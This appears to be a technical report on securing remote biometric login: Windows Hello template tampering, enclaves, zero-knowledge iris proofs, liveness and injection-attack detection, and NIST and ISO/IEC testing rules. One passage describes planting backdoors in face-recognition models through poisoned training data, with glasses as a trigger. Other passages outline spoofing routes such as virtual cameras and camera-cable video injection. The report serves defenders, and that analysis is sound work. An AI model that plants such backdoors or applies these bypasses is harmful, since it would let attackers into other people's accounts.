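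Most cameras cannot run a face model, so ESS runs face matching on the main processor. It isolates the model using virtualization-based security (VBS), in which a small program called a hypervisor runs beneath Windows and controls access to memory. The hypervisor reserves an area of memory that the camera can write to but ordinary Windows software cannot reach. Only software in the isolated environment can get the keys to the stored templates. After a match, that software uses a secure channel to authorise the TPM to use the login key. The channel is set up with information the TPM shares while the computer starts.

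| Design | Where the match runs | What protects the data on its way |
|---|---|---|
| Face ID | Secure Enclave | A signature and a random capture order |
| Touch ID | Secure Enclave | Encryption with a key from the factory |
| ESS, face | Isolated memory on the main processor | A memory area closed to ordinary Windows software |
| ESS, fingerprint | The sensor's own chip | The scan stays in the sensor, and a secure session carries the result |

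Each design assumes that the data reaching the matcher came from the sensor, but researchers have attacked the link between the two on laptops and phones. An attacker can also bypass the matcher with a PIN, which unlocks the same Windows keys. Seifert (2026), in *Hello Again*, recovered a four-digit PIN in 40 hours by physically attacking the memory that records failed attempts.

Software can also use a protected key too freely once it is unlocked. *Borrowing Windows Hello keys for authentication and persistence* shows that a program running in a user's open Windows session, without administrator rights, could make the login key sign data with no new PIN or biometric check. A signed request was valid for five minutes, but an attacker on another machine could exchange it for a login token valid for 90 days. The attack worked even though the key never left the TPM, because Windows did not require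 a fresh match for every signature. Microsoft left the technique possible, since it more or less follows from how the system works. For payments, a bank would want each match to authorise only one signature. Apple Pay is closer to this. An in-app or web payment needs a press of a physical button and a match, and the user has to start again if it isn't complete within 60 seconds.

### Changing the template in Windows Hello

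If an attacker can replace the template, even a perfectly accurate matcher will let in the wrong person. The German security company ERNW found that attackers could do this on Windows computers without ESS. It studied Windows Hello for Business, the version companies use for staff accounts, for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) explains that Windows keeps the templates in an encrypted database with a hash meant to reveal any change. The biometric service must open this database before anyone logs in, so everything needed to decrypt it is on the computer. An administrator, or malware with an administrator's rights, can therefore decrypt the database, change it and update the hash. In one demonstration, ERNW swapped the identities attached to the templates of two people enrolled on the same computer. The local administrator's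 face then unlocked the other person's account on the company network. In a later demonstration, ERNW planted a template the attacker had created on another machine.

Administrator control of one laptop shouldn't let someone log in to the company's network as a colleague. The attack makes this possible without copying the colleague's face, PIN or private key, so the finding matters even though an administrator already controls the computer.

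According to ERNW, moving the templates into the TPM would not help much. The TPM has little memory, and the biometric service would still have to read the templates without supplying a secret, so an administrator could do the same. Encrypting the templates with a TPM key has the same problem. A PIN avoids it because the user supplies a secret that the computer does not have. In principle a face could supply one too. Researchers have worked for years on deriving keys from biometrics, but this is difficult because a key has to be exactly the same every time and pictures of a face vary. ERNW expects that this approach would require a massive overhaul of Windows Hello.

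ESS uses the hypervisor to control which software can use the secrets already on the computer, rather than adding a secret from outside it. An administrator's programs in ordinary Windows can therefore no longer decrypt the templates. ERNW named ESS as the available mitigation and did not expect Microsoft to repair the standard design. The protection depends on the hypervisor, the firmware and the way the computer starts.

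Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* reports that Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) blocks the attack but that not all PCs support it. Face login with ESS needs particular chipsets and a built-in infrared camera with suitable firmware. Microsoft turns ESS on by default in its newer Copilot+ PCs, but users can turn it off to log in with an external camera, and on a shared computer the weakest setting applies to everyone.

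In November 2026 Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence* announced that Windows will ask for the PIN first after a restart and offer face and fingerprint only for later unlocks. Microsoft presents this mainly as a more predictable way to sign in, and as a pattern it will build further security on. If Microsoft chose to encrypt the templates with the PIN, entering it at each start could supply the secret that ERNW found missing.

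The BSI published the full 170-page study in July 2026, and ERNW announced it in *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026). According to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026), the study examined a 2021 business edition of Windows 10 and found weaknesses besides tampering. The researchers enrolled and logged in with a facial mask. When people enrolled wearing scarves and glasses, the system sometimes accepted someone else. Isolation alone would not prevent these false matches, because the protected matcher would still compare faces with the same poor template.

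### What protected hardware does for the model

Isolation can serve several purposes, and a system may achieve some without the others.

| What it provides | What an attacker could otherwise do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of code and weights | Replace the model or lower the threshold | Exploiting errors in the approved version |
| Secrecy of weights | Copy the model and calculate attacks on it | Attacks through queries or a substitute model |
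| Secrecy of templates | Steal stored biometric data | Copying the person's face from a photo |
| Attestation of the version | Run an old or altered matcher unnoticed | Exploiting an approved version that works badly |

Secure startup can stop a phone's owner from changing the face model while still letting them read its weights. Attestation is the benefit a bank is least likely to get from an ordinary phone. Apple tells the bank's app only whether the match succeeded, so the bank cannot see which face model was used. The bank would have more control over a matcher in an enclave on its own server, where it could check the program's hash, but customers would have to send their pictures over the network.

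For a biometric system, integrity usually matters more than the secrecy of the weights. Secret weights do stop an attacker from calculating directly how each pixel affects the score. But an attacker who can submit pictures and see scores can estimate this from outside. They choose a random pattern u, add a faint copy of it to the picture x, subtract the same copy, and compare the two scores:

slope ≈ (s(x + εu) − s(x − εu)) / 2ε

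Here s is the score and ε is a small number that sets the strength of the change. If ε is 0.01 and the scores are 0.301 and 0.299, the slope is 0.1, so adding more of the pattern should raise the score. Measuring each of the 37,632 numbers in a typical input separately would take 75,264 queries. Attackers need far fewer if they test only some patterns or search only among realistic faces. If the system returns only "yes" or "no", each answer reveals less and attackers need more queries, but similar searches still work.

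A transfer attack, prepared on a different model, may need no queries to the target at all. Kim and colleagues' computer-generated faces fooled Amazon's service even though its weights were secret. An attacker who can inject data and has a good photo of the customer may not need an adversarial example to pass the matcher, and the harder task is getting past presentation attack detection (PAD).

Limiting attempts and closing the input path therefore protect the matcher better than keeping its weights secret. Apple's devices ask for the passcode after five failed matches, so a thief cannot submit thousands of queries. The limit is less effective against someone studying their own phone, because they can enter their passcode and start again.

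### Splitting a network between an enclave and a faster processor

Large neural networks run slowly in an ordinary enclave, which cannot use the graphics processor (GPU) that normally speeds them up. Researchers have therefore tried to run most of the arithmetic outside the enclave and protect only what is necessary. Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* (2019), an influential early design, relies on the fact that most of a network's work is multiplying inputs by fixed tables of weights.

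Call a layer's weights W and its input x. The enclave hides x by adding random numbers r before sending it to the GPU, and afterwards removes their effect:

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

The enclave calculates Wr in advance and uses each r only once, so the GPU learns nothing about x. It then has to check that the GPU multiplied correctly. For this it keeps a secret list of random numbers q and the product qW, also calculated in advance, and tests whether

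q · y = (qW) · x

where y is the claimed result. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39). With q = (2, 1), qW is (5, 8), and both sides of the test equal 73. If the GPU returned (17, 40), the left side would be 74 and the enclave would reject it. Real systems use much larger numbers, so a false result has almost no chance of passing.

Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as running the whole network in an Intel SGX enclave when the enclave only checked the GPU's results. When the enclave also hid the inputs from the GPU, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many. The weights stayed visible to the GPU, so Slalom protects the customer's face and the correctness of the answer but not the developer's model.

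Later designs tried to protect the model by keeping only its most sensitive layers or weights in the enclave. Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested these designs in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) and found them less safe than people believed. Developers often start from a public model and train it further, so an attacker can fill in the hidden parts from the same public model and then repair the result with a little training. Running the whole model in the enclave prevented this but could make it up to 50 times slower. Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping the public model outside the enclave and putting all further training into small additions that run only inside it. They report the same protection as full isolation, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partitions.

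*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness in designs for large language models that scramble the private weights before sending them to the GPU. The scrambled weight vectors still pointed in much the same directions as the public model's, and the researchers used this similarity to undo the scrambling. They then designed a stronger method that also hides the directions.

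These studies mostly measured how well partitions keep secrets. In a biometric system, an attacker may also falsify the calculations done outside the enclave. If the enclave runs only the last few layers and accepts whatever the GPU sends, an attacker could record the intermediate numbers from a genuine unlock and replay them. That would be an injection attack in the middle of the network, and a signature on the camera's picture would not reveal it. The enclave needs to check every outside result with something like Slalom's test. Apple avoids the problem by placing part of its neural processor within the Secure Enclave, and newer server GPUs can also run a whole network in their own protected mode.

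### A proof in place of an enclave

A phone could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a program correctly, even if nobody trusts the phone. World, an identity project formerly called Worldcoin, proposed using such proofs for iris recognition. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and computes an iris code, a string of bits used as a template. World uses the codes to check that each person signs up only once.

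World expected to improve the program that computes the codes, and old and new codes might not be comparable. According to *Privacy Deep Dive*, a post from World's blog, users could either let World store their images and update their codes automatically, or return to an Orb after each change. The post also raised the possibility of updating the code on the user's own device. The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* reports that World later ended the storage option and gave users custody of their data, which made a local update more useful.

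In outline, the Orb signs the image x and sends it to the user's phone with the signature σ. When World releases a new program F, the phone computes the new code c = F(x). It then proves that it knows an x and a σ for which both of these hold:

σ is a valid Orb signature on x, and F(x) = c

World would not receive the image. A user with full control of the phone could run a different program, but could not produce a valid proof for a false code. The phone would therefore not need an enclave to prevent false codes, although malware could still steal the image from it.

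Proof systems of this kind turn a program into a long list of additions and multiplications. The phone first commits to its secret input, which hides the input but prevents the phone from changing it later. Random challenges then test the calculation, much as Slalom's secret q does, so the verifier does not have to repeat all the work. Iris codes suit this method better than most face recognition does. Computing one usually means applying fixed filters to the image, by multiplying and adding, and keeping only the sign of each result. A face model has many more steps. In 2021 the zkCNN system took 88 seconds to prove one run of a 16-layer image network with 15 million weights and 59 milliseconds to check the proof, but newer systems are faster.

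World built a version for phones. Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025), dated 2 January, covers the iris-code circuit (the program in the form the proof needs) and the implementation of Hyrax, a published proof protocol. The audit is evidence of working code, but not of a service in use.

The problems Least Authority listed are typical of the ways such a system can fail. The verifier did not check the shape and completeness of the proof data, or the length of the commitment to the input. Omissions like these can let a false proof through even if the mathematics is sound. The system also did not distinguish left irises from right ones. A correct proof covers only the statement its designers wrote, and that statement can be incomplete. Two further findings were that the user's private data could leak through the time a calculation took or through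 data left behind afterwards.

The proof still relies on the Orb. If someone extracted an Orb's signing key or got it to sign a false image, the phone could produce a valid proof from that image. World has published the Orb software that captures images and sends them to the app, so outsiders can at least examine it. Comparing a person's iris code with everyone else's is a separate step. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes a statement in which World says that three organisations do this together on encrypted codes that none of them can read.

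An old image is acceptable for updating an old code. For a bank login, the Orb or camera would also have to sign the bank's nonce, and the proof would have to cover it.

### When the approved model is faulty

Like attestation, a zero-knowledge proof ties a result to a particular program without showing that the program recognises faces accurately. A model that often confuses sisters can still be hashed, and an enclave will run it without altering it. The bank has to measure the model's error rates in tests on people like its customers.

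A planted backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added only about 50 manipulated pictures to the training data of a face-recognition model, and the attack then succeeded more than 90% of the time. The trigger could be a particular pair of glasses. A genuine camera would correctly sign a picture of someone wearing them, and a correctly attested model would accept it.

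Extensive testing cannot always rule this out. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will reveal. For some simpler kinds of model, even someone who can read the weights cannot find it. The bank therefore has to trust whoever trained the model and chose its data. It could rely less on them by requiring two models from unrelated developers to accept the same face, so that one developer's trigger would not be enough to gain access. However, the pair could wrongly reject more honest customers, up to 2% if each model rejected 1%.

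## The case for judging the content instead of trusting the device

Signing sensors and protected matchers both require the bank to trust hardware held by someone who may be an attacker. The opposing view is that the bank should treat everything a phone sends as possibly false and decide on its own server whether a selfie shows the live customer.

### The 2020 comment to NIST

When NIST (2020) asked the public how to revise its digital identity rules, one response stated this view unusually strongly. The comment is unsigned, so its author's commercial interest is unclear, but its proposals would favour companies that sell server-based face checks, such as the British firm iProov. The comment refers to assuring the user's "genuine presence", and *Protecting citizens & consumers online*, by iProov's founder, Bud (2022), calls the company's product "Genuine Presence Assurance". That resemblance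 isn't enough to establish who wrote the comment. iProov has defended part of the same position under its own name. In a 2023 submission to NIST, Cowie, who works on policy for the company, wrote that human operators are worse than liveness tests at spotting deepfakes.

The 2020 commenter's main premise is that nobody can keep trusting a device that belongs to the user, because attackers can simulate a whole phone, including its identity, and the simulation's signals look the same as a genuine phone's. NIST allows a biometric only alongside a physical device, on the theory that an attacker then has to defeat two separate things. The commenter concluded that the two aren't separate if the face check relies on trusting the device, since an attacker who defeats the device has then defeated both.

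Suppose an attacker controls the phones of 1 in 100 targets and can fool the bank's face check 1 time in 100. If the two are independent, the attacker succeeds against 1 target in 10,000. If controlling the phone is also enough to get past the face check, the attacker succeeds against 1 in 100, so the face check adds no protection.

The argument works well against a face check that relies on the phone's operating system. It is weaker against a signing sensor, because the malware doesn't have the sensor's private key, and the commenter gave no example of anyone obtaining such a key. A server-based check also depends partly on the phone. An attacker who controls the phone can inject a video instead of holding up a mask, which is harder for the server to detect.

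The commenter also wanted NIST to require central presentation attack detection (PAD). A detector on a phone gives attackers a copy to study, and they can try forgeries on it for weeks without anyone noticing. The commenter said this was why outsiders so quickly fooled the Samsung S8's iris scanner and the iPhone X's Face ID, by this account within days of each launch. With a central detector, the bank sees the failed attempts, can learn from them, and can change the detector without showing attackers what it changed. The two examples don't prove much, since in both cases people held fakes in front of the sensor, which they could also have tried against a server. But it seems right that a detector is easier to beat when attackers can practise on it in private for as long as they like.

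The commenter also rejected NIST's argument for local comparison. They replied that moving the comparison changes the type of attack but not its scale, and that where the matcher runs hardly matters as long as PAD is central. This reply does not address the theft of stored templates, which could affect every customer at once.

### What a server can look for

A server that distrusts the phone has to find evidence in the selfie itself, or in how the phone responds to requests.

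Artefact detection looks for traces that forgery software leaves behind. ISO/IEC's examples include unusual blur around the mouth or eyes and an unexpected picture resolution. Deepfakes generated live tend to have more of these flaws because the attacker has no time to find and repair them. The server can also provoke flaws, for example by prompting the user to pass an object in front of their face.

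Another approach is to ask the user to do something an old recording is unlikely to show, such as turning their head left, then up, then right. With four directions and five movements, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. ISO/IEC suggests that a hundred or more possible sequences can prevent attacks prepared in advance, if the server chooses the sequence and encrypts it so the attacker can't learn it early. However, an attacker using live face-swapping software can perform the movements while the software puts the real user's face on top. The challenge then only forces the attacker to use a live forgery, which is easier to detect than one prepared in advance.

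The device can also carry out a challenge without the user doing anything. The server might tell the camera to change focus in a certain pattern and check that the face blurs and sharpens to match. It can also make the screen flash a random series of colours and look for their reflection on the skin. In one colour channel, the brightness of a point on the face at time t is roughly

I(t) = ρ(A + gL(t))

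Here ρ is the share of light that the skin reflects, A is the light from the room, L(t) is the light from the screen, and g is how strongly the screen illuminates that point. Subtracting one video frame from another removes the room light:

I(t₁) − I(t₂) = ρg(L(t₁) − L(t₂))

On a real face close to the screen, g is larger at the nose than near the ears, while on a flat photograph it varies much less. The colours also serve as a visual nonce. Six colours and eight flashes give about 1.7 million sequences, so a recording from an earlier session will almost certainly show the wrong one. The method works less well in bright sunlight, where the screen adds little to the light on the face. An attacker with a good three-dimensional model of the customer's face could also calculate the right reflections and add them to a forgery, if they could do so fast enough.

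A further check compares the video with the phone's motion sensors. If the phone turns by an angle θ, a distant background shifts by about f × tan θ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a turn of 2° should move the background by about 35 pixels. If the gyroscope recorded a turn but the background stayed still, someone has probably replaced the video.

Phone apps can do more of this than web pages, because they have more control over the camera. But all the evidence reaches the server through the phone, so an attacker who can replace the video may also be able to replace the motion readings with ones that fit it. These checks make forgery more complicated, but they don't give the bank anything as definite as a valid signature.

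### Detecting a virtual camera

A virtual camera is a program that presents itself to other software as a camera and supplies whatever video its user chooses. In a study published in December 2025, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity-checking company Verigram tried to detect such programs in web browsers without looking at the picture.

A physical camera usually needs time to change its settings because the hardware has to adjust. A virtual camera makes the change in software, often much faster, and sometimes signals a change it has not made. The researchers' web app therefore requested eight different picture heights, from 11 to 10,001 pixels, and six frame rates, from 1 to 200 per second. For each request, it recorded the requested value, the value the browser reported, the value the camera delivered and the response time. In two sample sessions on Linux with the same browser,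 a real camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to respond to a request for 640 pixels, and the virtual camera delivered only 360.

No single measurement separated the two kinds of camera reliably, so the researchers trained models that combine many small decision trees. They had 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept 20% of the data for the final test. They reported two error rates that most tests in this field use. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the detector classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine sessions it classifies as attacks.

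| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine sessions rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The bottom row has little statistical support because the test set held only about 560 attacks, so 0.1% corresponds to roughly half an attack. The data may also make the task look easier than it is. About 57% of the attacks came from desktop computers, compared with under 10% of the genuine sessions, and on Linux there were 225 attacks and nine genuine sessions. Browsers and operating systems respond differently to camera requests, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising a desktop computer, without learning much about virtual cameras. However, the researchers say that training on a larger dataset improved the results noticeably.

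Even the mildest setting would be hard to use alone. If 100 of every 10,000 sessions were attacks, the detector would catch 90 of them and flag about 1,445 honest customers, so 94% of its alarms would be false. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend combining it with other checks, and a bank could use an alarm to trigger a stricter check instead of a rejection. The method also misses injection that doesn't use a virtual camera, such as overwriting a real camera's video. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could falsify the measurements too, but think this would usually take more expertise and effort than it was worth. It might be worthwhile for an attacker who can reuse the work against thousands of accounts.

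### Two classes of defence in the draft standard

The draft standard ISO/IEC 25456 divides injection attack detection (IAD) into defences against the injection method and defences against the injected material.

| Class | Type of defence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection method | Detecting changes to the system | Noticing that the user has removed the phone's built-in restrictions |
| Injection method | Detecting injection | Virtual-camera detection |
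| Injection method | Slowing the attacker down | Attempt counters and disguised program code |
| Injection method | Device authentication and secure messaging | A signature on the biometric sample |
| Injected material | Challenge-response | A random series of head movements |
| Injected material | Artefact detection | Finding blur around the mouth |

This scheme therefore counts signed messaging as a form of IAD, in the same class as virtual-camera detection. ISO/IEC recommends using both classes, so that an attacker needs both a working route and a convincing fake. If a virtual-camera detector and an artefact detector each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would pass both. But combining detectors also increases false alarms. If the two rejected 14.6% and 5% of genuine sessions, together they would reject about 19%.

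The draft requires developers to cryptographically protect the whole channel from the capture device to the biometric system, but its evaluation does not cover how well secure elements and similar mechanisms work. An evaluator might find that injection fails because the server rejects unsigned pictures, but never examine whether an attacker could extract the signing key. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a signing chain is secure, and a bank relying on such a chain would need a separate evaluation of its key storage, certificates and revocation process.

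The evaluation has three levels. The lowest requires two or three days in a laboratory, or only a declaration by the developer. The middle level requires at least 10 kinds of fake, two injection methods and 25 days of work, and the highest requires 15 kinds, three methods and at least 30 days.

When an attack succeeds, the evaluator gives it points for the effort it took to discover and the effort it takes to repeat. An attack that took an expert five days to develop would get 3 points for time and 5 for expertise. If a less skilled person could then repeat it within a day, that would add 3 and 2. Ordinary equipment, public information and a face photo from the internet would add nothing, so the total would be 13, before any points for getting past a human supervisor. This counts as a "basic" attack, which a product must stop to pass. Attacks with 40 or more points are "high" and don't count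 against a product that seeks only the middle level, so such a product can pass even if the laboratory broke it with one.

The ISO/IEC draft builds on a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, which CEN published in November 2024. Sweden's standards institute now lists a 2026 edition, which, like the ISO/IEC draft, excludes the evaluation of secure elements. The ISO/IEC standard was still in development in July 2026, when Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that it would probably keep a weighted scale of attack difficulty. In *Injection attack*, Carta (2025) describes himself as the editor of both the CEN and ISO/IEC documents and the director of CLR Labs, which sells evaluations of this kind. Running these tests gives him relevant expertise, but a testing company also benefits when buyers require certificates.

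### What recent tests measured

Most published IAD results are perfect scores. Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, counted eight providers that had passed independent assessments by September 2026. In October, Idemia Public Security blocked every attack in an evaluation by the Australian laboratory BixeLab (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*). In 2025, Oz Forensics' web, Android and iOS versions had an APCER and a BPCER of 0%, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*.

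The value of a perfect score depends on how many attacks the laboratory tried and how varied they were. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that BixeLab also tested a system from the American company Aware with 600 injection attacks, using 10 kinds of fake and four injection methods. None succeeded, and the system rejected no genuine users. If each such attack had an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 600 would fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, so the test can rule out success rates above roughly 1 in 200 for such attacks with 95% confidence.

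That calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The 2020 commenter thought this reasonable for photographs, screens and most masks, because these fakes no longer improve much. The commenter suggested that, over at least 1,000 tests, no more than 0.1% of these attacks should succeed and no more than 5% of genuine users should be rejected. But even 1,000 attacks with no successes would only rule out success rates above 0.3%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. For injected forgeries, which change quickly, the commenter rejected any fixed pass mark and said an independent team should instead judge how much effort a successful attack takes, how long it keeps working, and whether others can reuse it. The points in the ISO/IEC draft cover the effort to develop and repeat an attack, but not how long it keeps working.

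A system can also get a perfect score without having its content checks tested. iProov (2026) describes a 40-day evaluation by the laboratory Ingenium, which had at least three injection methods and 15 kinds of fake available. None of the injection methods worked, so the evaluators never delivered the fake faces. The ISO/IEC draft similarly lets evaluators skip making fakes if they can't get an injection method to work. iProov's system evidently made injection difficult, and iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports a false rejection rate of 1.3% in the same test. The result is evidence for blocking injection, but it doesn't show whether the server would have recognised a deepfake that got through.

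The US Department of Homeland Security compares more products side by side in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). The March 2026 results cover presentation attacks, so they show how well PAD handles fakes in front of a camera but don't directly measure defences against injection. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* counts six active systems, which usually ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which analyse ordinary pictures. Identy.io's own announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), explains that real users went through the whole capture process with the active systems, while the passive ones processed samples collected earlier. Scores from the two groups are therefore hard to compare.

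The systems' performance varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes PAD as a whole as "far worse than matching". Identy.io's active system was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks. Aware entered one active and one passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the active one blocked every attack in classes A and B, and the passive one blocked every attack in class C. Paravision (2026) announced that its system was the only passive one to meet all the department's thresholds, and that it beat the best active system on security and user experience. No system can accept fewer attacks than Identy.io's zero, so Paravision must have used another measure of security or compared itself with a different active system.

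An earlier round showed even larger differences. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems stopped every attack, but one had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts, where the median was 2%. The type of phone also affected the results significantly. A bank therefore learns very little from knowing that a product has liveness detection, and needs results for the product and phones it plans to use.

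Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that the department is expanding its tests to include the kind of attack that most worried the 2020 commenter. In Europe, testing is becoming compulsory for some companies under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identity and trust services. Qualified trust service providers, which offer legally recognised electronic signatures and similar services, have until the end of 2026 to get their biometrics tested under rules from the standards body ETSI. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher accuracy (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*).

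### The problem of keeping up

Supporters of trusted hardware reply that a content check has to be rebuilt every time forgeries improve. A detector can only use differences between genuine and forged pictures, and better generators leave fewer of them. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources of data with the total variation distance D, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For any detector,

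share of forgeries rejected − share of genuine pictures rejected ≤ D

If D is 0.3, a detector that rejects 1% of genuine pictures can catch at most 31% of forgeries, however much training data it has, but this limit does not apply to a signature check.

Random challenges are the best content-based answer to this. They let the server compare a forgery with genuine responses to a request the attacker learned about only seconds earlier, so D may stay large even when generators can make excellent pictures given enough time. How long this advantage lasts depends on how fast live forgery improves, and nobody has proved that it will last.

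Some people who work on identity checks accept that attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other indefinitely. In comments collected by the industry group STA (2023), Michael Harris predicted that liveness testing would "ALWAYS lag behind" new techniques. Cowie (2024), in *Digital Identity Draft Guidelines Query*, told NIST that iProov updates its algorithm three or four times a week and that external laboratories couldn't possibly retest every version. At that rate, iProov would make about 20 updates during a 40-day test. Certificates, however, apply to particular versions. For example, BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* covers version 9.7.83 of FaceTec's mobile software and 9.7.76 of its web software.

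Cowie proposed combining occasional external tests with internal tests and independent audits of the company's procedures. That seems a sensible compromise, but the bank then has to trust the vendor's process, much as a bank that relies on signatures has to trust the sensor's maker. Detectors also have the advantage of fast updates, since a vendor can send a new one to its own servers in an afternoon, while a flaw in a sensor's hardware may remain until customers replace their phones. Even with signing sensors, a bank would still have to keep its PAD up to date.

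### What NIST decided in 2025

The next edition of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63-4, draws on both positions. In the volume on authentication, Temoshok and colleagues use SHALL for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for permissions.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| PAD for faces | SHALL |
| PAD for irises and fingerprints | SHOULD |
| Running PAD on the user's device or centrally | MAY do either |
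| Determining the performance and integrity of the sensor and the device around it | SHOULD |
| Comparing the biometric locally | SHOULD |
| With central comparison, authenticating the sensor or endpoint before capture | SHALL |
| With central comparison, using an authenticated and protected channel | SHALL |
| With central comparison, accepting only certain sensors or models | MAY |

The 2020 commenter got part of what they wanted. NIST now requires PAD for faces and has lowered its recommended limit on successful presentation attacks from 10% to 7%, although the commenter had suggested 0.1%. NIST did not move PAD to the server. It still prefers local comparison and still states that PAD needs further trust in the sensor or processing.

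A verifier can judge a sensor by authenticating it as a known device, relying on tests against biometric performance standards, or checking signed metadata, such as an attestation, while the system is running. A performance test shows that a type of sensor works well, but not that a particular selfie came from that type of sensor. NIST recommends that verifiers in federal enterprise systems use attestation to check where authenticators come from and what they can do. Elsewhere, NIST permits verifiers to use it as one part of a risk assessment, which leaves room for customers whose devices can't provide it.

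The guidelines also limit how a vendor can update its detector. Verifiers may use customers' samples for research only with explicit consent, and must erase them immediately afterwards. A service would therefore need customers' permission to retrain its detector on their selfies.

A bank that followed these rules and compared selfies on its own server could not distrust the device altogether, because it would have to authenticate the sensor or the endpoint first. Authenticating the endpoint is not the same as authenticating the sensor. A phone can authenticate itself with a key while its operating system passes on an injected video, whereas a sensor that signs each picture ties the key to the picture. NIST requires the channel to start at the sensor or at an endpoint that resists replacement of its sensor, but such an endpoint could still let an attacker replace the camera's data in software.

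## Whether false data can get in before the signature

If an attacker can insert false data between the sensor and the signing key, the bank receives a deepfake that passes every cryptographic check, because the signature, certificate and nonce are all valid. The risk depends mostly on where in the phone the signing happens and which functions can use the key.

### Four places to sign

The signing key can be in the app, the operating system, an enclave or the sensor chip, and an attacker can try to replace the data anywhere between the sensor and the key.

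| Where the key signs | What the signature shows | Where false data can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| App | The app received this picture | Operating system, driver or cable |
| Operating system | The operating system received it | An altered driver, or the cable |
| Enclave | Protected software received it | The cable, or memory with the wrong access settings |
| Sensor chip | This chip produced these readings | The scene, or the sensor's own electronics |

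Signing data in the app is the easiest option to introduce because it needs no new hardware. The app can keep its key in a secure element, but that protects only the key, and the app still signs whatever the operating system gives it. Jang (2025) calls this "garbage in, gospel out" in *Signing Right Away*.

When the operating system signs sensor data, it keeps out false data from a malicious app, but not from someone who has taken over the system or its camera driver. A report in August 2026 described software that replaces a phone's camera feed before apps receive it. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) cites a similar attack on other sensors from 2016, in which a helper service started through Android's debugging interface let malicious apps inject readings that other apps then used.

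An enclave can have exclusive use of a sensor connection or an area of memory, so the operating system can't access the data before it is signed. This protection depends on correct settings. Noori and Shepherd mention a flaw in Qualcomm's protected environment that let one trusted program read from a sensor connection another had opened. On some NXP chips, insecure settings let ordinary software bypass TrustZone's memory protection. Even with the right settings, an enclave usually can't verify what device is connected to it.

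If the key is in the sensor chip, as in Apple Reference Image, false data inserted on the cable fails the signature check. An attacker then has to deceive the sensor, interfere with its electronics or steal the key. However, every sensor needs its own key and certificate, and enough circuitry to process pictures as fast as it captures them.

### The camera cable

The sensor usually sends its pictures to the processor over the Camera Serial Interface 2 (CSI-2), a standard from the MIPI Alliance. In its ordinary form, CSI-2 carries raw pixels without encryption or authentication. It adds checksums to catch errors caused by electrical noise, which was probably the designers' main concern for a short cable inside a closed device. But anyone can compute a checksum, so an attacker who sends different pixels can send the matching checksum too.

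Jang notes that commercially available hardware can convert other video into a valid CSI-2 signal. The processor would treat this video as coming from its own camera, and an app or enclave might then sign it. Jang does not report testing this on a phone. The attacker would have to open the phone and work on its internal connections, which is a serious obstacle for a thief with little time but less of one for a fraudster who can prepare their own phone at home.

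Jang's design makes the sensor authenticate every frame. The sensor and processor first prove their identities to each other and agree on a secret session key k. In simplified form, the sensor then sends each frame, with its number i, as

Cᵢ = Encrypt(k, frameᵢ)

Tᵢ = MAC(k, i ∥ Cᵢ)

The tag T is a message authentication code (MAC), like the HMAC that some Windows sensors return after a match. The processor rejects a false frame because its tag is wrong, and a recorded frame because its number is old.

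Despite the title of Jang's paper, an enclave in the main processor, not the sensor, signs the picture. The enclave checks the tags, decrypts the frame and converts it to an ordinary picture, then signs the result with the device's private key. The tags depend on a shared secret, so the bank can't check them itself and has to trust the enclave's check. But because the enclave signs the finished picture, the bank doesn't have to link processed pixels to a signature on raw data.

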